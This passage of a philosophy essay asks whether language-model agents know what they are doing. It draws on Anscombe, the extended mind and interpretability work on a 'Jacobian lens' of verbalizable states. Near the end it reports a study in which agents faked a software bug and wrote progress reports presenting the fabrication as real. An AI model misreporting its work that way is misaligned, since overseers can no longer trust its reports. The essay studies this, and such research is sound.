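Yet the same model can rebuild the cache from the text, which Beckmann and Butlin say is standard practice when a conversation moves to another server. They leave open whether this restores the interrupted instance or creates a new one that has repeated its predecessor's history. Either way, the text preserves far more than Otto's notebook does, since nobody could restore Otto from his notes.

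### Edits, summaries, copies and handovers

The boundary seems to matter most when someone alters the transcript. Suppose again that someone replaces the agent's renaming command with one that deletes `load_config`. If the transcript is part of the agent, this is like altering its memory, and if not, it is like falsifying a document the agent reads. The title of *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) refers to erasing a model's memories, which fits the first description. The paper represents months or years of contact between a user and an assistant as a numbered sequence of messages. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what someone else had written in his notebook, but decline to give a general answer. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

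Choosing between "surgery" and "forgery" doesn't tell us whether the agent will carry on with the deletion or notice it and undo it. Only noticing it is much like observation, and both responses are possible whether we count the context window as part of the acting system or as an external record.

Summaries are a bigger problem for the proposals themselves. When a harness condenses a long transcript, a separate call to a model may write the summary that then appears in the agent's context. The summary is always there and easy to use, and the agent will probably trust it, but the agent may never have endorsed any of it. By the definition Congdon quotes, an instance is a successor only if it receives its predecessor's history. A summary isn't that history, so on a strict reading the thread ends whenever the harness condenses the text.

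The virtual instance has a similar problem. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a conversation gets a new mind when it gets a new model, because the new model replaces all the stored states with its own, many of which have different content. Condensing the transcript also replaces the stored states with different ones, although the weights stay the same. Either the same weights are enough for one agent to continue, or a coding agent whose transcript is condensed during a day's work is several agents in a row. The first seems better, since people also forget most of what they did last week and keep the gist. But a person's gist is what remains of her own memory, whereas the agent may receive its gist as a finished text.

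Software can also copy a conversation and continue it twice. One copy of the renaming agent might go on to run the tests while the other undoes the renaming. Both transcripts contain the edit command, and the two copies have equal claims to have issued it. But they can't both be the agent that issued it, because they are now two agents doing different things. Derek Parfit discussed copies of people in his Branch Line case. As Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* summarizes the case, a future copy of me wouldn't be me, but I would have just as much reason to care about it, so identity isn't what matters. Copying an agent likewise makes "I renamed the function" doubtful, but not "I am running the tests", and Anscombe's question is about what someone is doing now.

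The proposals disagree about what happens when another model takes over halfway. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch after the first two words of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The new model receives those words but not the cached states that were leading to "rabbit", so it may complete the line as "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". Chalmers's view implies that one quasi-agent has written the whole line, while Beckmann and Butlin's implies that a second mind has finished what the first began.

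Congdon imagines switching models at every token, say between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and expects the text to remain coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each is about one token long. He thinks many current models already raise this problem, because they send different tokens through different sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin have a good answer to the sub-network case, since all the tokens still share the same attention layers, so information passes between positions as usual. They have no such answer when the whole model changes at every token, and would presumably have to accept a new mind each time.

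Keeling and Street avoid the difficulty by locating the character in the conversation. They hold that its mind emerges from the exchange between user and software, in which each predicts the other, and that attributing beliefs to it is the most efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. On this view, several models can sustain one character. But a second model that takes over in the middle of an edit command still has to get the first half from the text. Similarly, a cook who takes over a colleague's half-made sauce has to look in the pan to find out what he was making, but once she has taken over, she knows what she is making.

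### Observing what is inside

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Otto gets his information by perception, while Inga does not. They reply that if Otto and his notebook form one system, the flow of information between them is "not perceptual at all" for that system, because nothing outside it is acting on it. If the same holds for an agent and its transcript, the agent would not observe its earlier tokens, just as Inga does not observe her memory, and the third premise of the transcript argument looks false.

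This would follow only if observing meant taking in something from outside, and Anscombe didn't use the word that way. If the woman at the desk went by a tingle in her knee, she would be observing, even though the tingle is inside her. A runner who takes her own pulse is also observing. Conversely, the painter's wall is outside him, but on Anscombe's view he knows without observation that he is painting it yellow. Otto can therefore use his notebook to observe himself even if Clark and Chalmers are right about where his mind ends. Suppose he stops on 50th Street, having forgotten why he is out, and reads "Going to the museum". He has learned what he is doing by reading the entry.

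Where the boundary is drawn settles whose action a report is about. When a second model takes over after the edit and says "I renamed the function", its report is true if the agent is the thread and false if the agent is the virtual instance. But in both cases the second model learned of the renaming from the transcript.

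## Whether anything in a forward pass could be practical knowledge

Wherever we draw the agent's boundary, the agent has practical knowledge only if one of its states passes all four tests. The state must guide the action (production), set the standard the action has to meet (error), represent it as an action of a certain kind (description), and be something the agent can put into words (expression). A language model has three plausible candidates for such a state, and their results on the tests are roughly as follows.

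| Test | Next-token probabilities | A planned later word | A stored commitment to a topic or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Partial pass, in the model's own turn | Pass in some models | Probable pass |
| Error | Fail | Untested | Mixed evidence |
| Description | Fail | At most "writing this word" | Possible pass in one simple task |
| Expression | Fail | Probable pass | Not shown for the state that guides the action |

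### Forecasting the user's words and producing one's own

Suppose the programmer writes, "Please rename `load_config` to `read_config`." As the network processes this request, it can calculate at each position how likely each token is to come next. After "to" it might give `read_config` a probability of 0.4 (treating the name as one token). This is only a forecast of the programmer's next word, which is already written, so the system doesn't sample from the probabilities. Later, halfway through writing its own edit command, the network gives `read_config` a probability of 0.99. The same weights do the same kind of calculation, but this time the system samples the next token from the probabilities and adds it to the command.

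Shanahan holds that a language model only predicts sequences, so on his view forecasting is basic. An engineer could even turn the model's forecasting of the programmer's request into writing it, by running the sampler during the user's turn. So in a model without post-training, the difference between forecasting and writing seems to lie entirely in what the software does with the probabilities.

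This isn't yet an objection to the model, since the shopper's list and the detective's list can also have the same words and differ only in how the two men use them. But connecting a forecast to an action doesn't make it an intention. If the detective wrote down each morning what he expected the shopper to buy, and a grocer, without telling him, delivered whatever he had written, his forecasts would cause the purchases. Yet if he wrote "butter" and margarine arrived, he would conclude that he had guessed wrong, and he would have no reason to send it back. His forecast fails the error test because it causes the delivery but he doesn't use it to correct the delivery.

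Next-token probabilities fail that test even more clearly. If "Renaming" has a probability of 0.6 and "Changing" 0.3, and sampling draws "Changing", nothing has gone wrong, because a word with a probability of 0.3 should be drawn about three times in ten. If sampling drew the wrong function name against odds of 99 to 1, we would call it a slip, but only because the programmer had asked for `read_config`. Someone who knew only the probabilities would call it bad luck. The probabilities are also assigned to tokens, so they don't represent the agent as renaming anything, and the agent doesn't express them when it says what it is doing.

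### What post-training changes

The first stage of training takes the text as given and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. Any mismatch counts as an error in the network's prediction, just as a mismatch counts as an error in the detective's list. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a command, a test passes or fails, and training makes similar commands more or less likely. A command that breaks the program is a failure in what the model did, and the probabilities no longer have to match someone else's text.

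But training measures this failure against a reward, not against anything the model represented itself as doing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists among an agent's capacities the ability to revise its expectations when an outcome doesn't match them, but a good forecaster can do that too. When the shopper has "butter" on his list but not in his basket, he keeps the list as it is and changes what is in the basket. The question is whether training gives a model that response.

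Training does seem to change how the network treats the user's words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this at Anthropic with a technique that lists the words a model is disposed to say. They calculate how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would change the last layer, at the same position and at every later one, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

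J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t), for all t′ ≥ t,

where h is the residual stream and t and t′ are positions in the text. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the network's final read-out step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a high score for "spider" means that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later, and not just in this context. They call this the Jacobian lens.

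In one test, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain has gone. Partway through this message, the lens returned "pain", "now" and "feels" for a base model. For the post-trained version, it returned "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", which belong to the assistant's reaction rather than the user's sentence. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training frees positions in the user's message for the assistant's thoughts because the model no longer needs to predict the user's next token.

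If they are right, the user's words and the model's own differ in more than what the software does with the output, because the network has partly stopped predicting the user's words and started preparing its reply. But the evidence comes from a few small sets of prompts, and the set about bereavement has only nine. And preparing a reply needn't involve the shopper's direction of fit, since an onlooker who expected the assistant to warn the user might also have "dangerous" in mind.

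### States that can be both reported and used

The main part of the paper is relevant to the expression test. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations, the model answered "Rugby".

They then checked whether any representation of a concept would have this effect. They split their patterns for various concepts into a part built from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical pattern's variance. Yet swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. They call the set of states built from a few word directions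 the J-space.

The model also reasons with these states. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model gave 8. Replacing the state for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither word was in the text. Such replacements succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on a set of two-step questions.

Much of what controls the model's writing lies outside the J-space. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The state it used to report the language was therefore not the one that kept it writing in Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width without a character count in the J-space,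 though a count appeared there when a question required one.

A person can normally both control what she is doing and say what it is. A bilingual speaker who is speaking Spanish can tell you so, and she would correct herself if she slipped into French. In these results, one state in the model guided the language of the text and another supplied the answer about it, so neither state did both. A planned rhyme comes closer to doing both. Exchanging "fight" for "light" changed the end of a line and the word before it, so the model seems to hold such a plan in the same format that it uses for reports. To show that the model can report the plan itself, researchers would still have to change the plan and ask the model how the line will end.

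The lens finds states by their effect on words, so we should expect those states to affect reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that this makes the J-space an unfalsifiable measure of consciousness. The objection matters less here because the expression test is about what an agent can put into words, and because the effects on multi-step reasoning were not built into the method.

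Anthropic published three responses to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that his team replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory, but expects the lens to miss some of its contents and to return some false positives. In another, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that models can report and reason with certain representations, but are not convinced that these form a unified stream. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other. Such a separation would matter for practical knowledge, since an agent has to connect the name it is writing with the renaming,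 and the renaming with the programmer's request.

### Motor commands

A state that reliably produces the right words may be only a motor command. When a person waves, signals to her muscles move her arm, but they aren't her knowledge that she is waving, and she can't say what they are. This objection works well against the next-token probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues call the last few layers "motor" layers. When Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens returned "orange" in the middle layers but "edly" in the last few, the end of the word "crookedly" that Claude was copying.

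A planned word is harder to dismiss in this way, because many different operations can use a state in the J-space, while a command to a muscle serves only one movement. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

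The boundary between the two kinds of state is not very firm. Gurnee and colleagues say they located it partly after the fact and have no principled definition of it, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. An experiment inspired by a test the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested gives a better idea of what the different layers do. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model when it was told to name the implied country, but when told to name a different one, it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often.

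Dehaene and Naccache say this is consistent with the later layers carrying the intention to output a word, though a motor command would have the same effect. The earlier state is not a command to say "France", because the model needed it in order to avoid saying "France". For the same reason, it can't simply mean "I am going to say 'France'", so it doesn't represent the act either.

### Representing a word and representing an act

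An intention to write "light" is about the act of writing that word, whereas a representation of "light" might be only about the word, or about light. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the view that a speaker's intention settles what an ambiguous word refers to. If Sita says a bat is stuck in the window, the belief she intends to express determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. On this view, a speaker's intention contains something that a list of tokens leaves out.

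One difficulty is that the lens returns single tokens without any grammar. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be present without the lens showing how the model relates them. So if "I am renaming a function" doesn't appear in the lens's output, that is no evidence that the model doesn't represent itself as doing so.

Other readouts come closer to describing an act. While Claude was counting to five, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In another test, researchers gave the model a record of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its last choice or switch, answering with a single letter. Before it answered, the lens returned words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. When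 the researchers swapped these, the model chose the other letter.

"Switch" describes what the model does in writing "B", much as "renaming a function" describes what the agent does in writing `read_config`. Because "switch" was not itself a token the model was about to write, it is the best evidence so far that a stored commitment can pass the description test. A sceptic could say that "switch" only represents the correct answer to a puzzle. But for an agent that has to act at once, working out what to do and deciding to do it may be hard to separate, and on Anscombe's view, practical reasoning ends in an action, not in a further statement about what would be best. The sceptic would have a stronger case if the model represented "switch", wrote "A", and then carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

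### Whether models treat departures as mistakes

Models sometimes correct a departure from a stable preference. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, read an inserted paragraph in favour of blockbuster games and then chose indie ones. Gurnee and colleagues got a different result from Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its answer with the option it had not preferred. Immediately after the inserted choice, the lens returned "BUT" much more strongly than in the base model. Yet the model went on to argue for the inserted option in 88 per cent of cases, and never for the one it had preferred.

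Shoppers who notice the margarine don't usually argue that it was the better buy, unless they have changed their minds or didn't much mind which they bought. The model's "BUT" may register a mismatch, but it didn't keep the answer from changing. When the inserted text was a factual error or misstated another person's preference, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise nearly always corrected it or stopped. But those corrections don't show that the model has the shopper's direction of fit, because a detective also corrects false statements.

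A test in which the instruction concerned the model's own thinking gave a more promising result. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, and so did words such as "damn" and "failed". Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of these trials in the post-trained model and 17 per cent in the base model, but never when the instruction was to think about the concept. Failing to do what one was trying to do is the right sort of mistake for the error test. But the researchers caution that the instruction itself may have caused these words to appear, whether or not the model failed.

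### An intention and a text to compare it with

A stored commitment also seems to affect a model's judgment of whether someone prefilled its answer, since changing the cached states at the question can change the verdict. This suggests another objection, that a model comparing a stored intention with the text it reads would know each in a different way. Anscombe rejected this two-factor view.

The objection treats how the model judged who wrote the text as evidence about how it could know what it was writing at the time. A person who finds a strange word in her own letter may also compare it with what she meant to write, but it doesn't follow that she relied on such comparisons to know what she was writing as she wrote it. Similarly, the man who pressed the wrong button needs some way of finding out that he did, but when he presses the right one he may know what he is doing without checking.

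The two-factor view may also be true of people, as the experiment with inserted words suggested. If so, a model with a stored intention and the ability to read its output might know its actions in much the way people know theirs. But people would then lack the special kind of knowledge that Anscombe believed they have.

### Looking at the whole action

On the formal reading of Anscombe, no single inner item is the agent's knowledge. Schwenkler illustrates this with questions to Vashti, a cook who is moving her hand to crack an egg, cracking the egg to make a soufflé, and making the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her answers show how the parts of one action fit together, and they needn't report anything that went through her mind beforehand.

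The renaming agent can give a similar series of answers. It is writing `read_config` to complete an edit command, issuing the command to rename the function, and renaming the function because the programmer asked it to. If it then runs the tests and fixes a reference it missed, its actions fit its answers. Anscombe compares asking "Why?" about an action to asking what a sentence says. We don't answer the second question by looking for a separate meaning in each mark on the board. This comparison makes the objection about motor commands much weaker, because token probabilities could contribute to an action as letters do to a sentence, without any one of them representing the whole.

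But a second model could read the transcript and give the same series of answers, and its account would have no effect on the renaming. So even on the formal reading, where no inner state is itself the knowledge, evidence about inner states still matters because it can show whether the agent's account and its action have a common source.

Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of such a link. They cut off records of agents at work partway and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with reflections based on ethical principles, without training it on how to carry out the tasks. Later they tested it without asking for reflections. In 27 cases, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one, and the model had to write the progress report. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting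 it as real), its average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, but the same removal did not affect the original model's score.

Training the model's answers to interruptions therefore also changed how it acted when uninterrupted. We would expect this if its answers and actions draw on some of the same states. But the training taught general principles rather than descriptions of particular acts, and Nanda thinks various theories of language models could have led someone to try this training. To find the same link in the renaming agent, researchers who swapped its cached task would have to check both its next command and its answer to "What are you doing?" If only the answer changed, the agent would be describing one task while carrying out another, like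 the model that called a passage French and continued it in Spanish.
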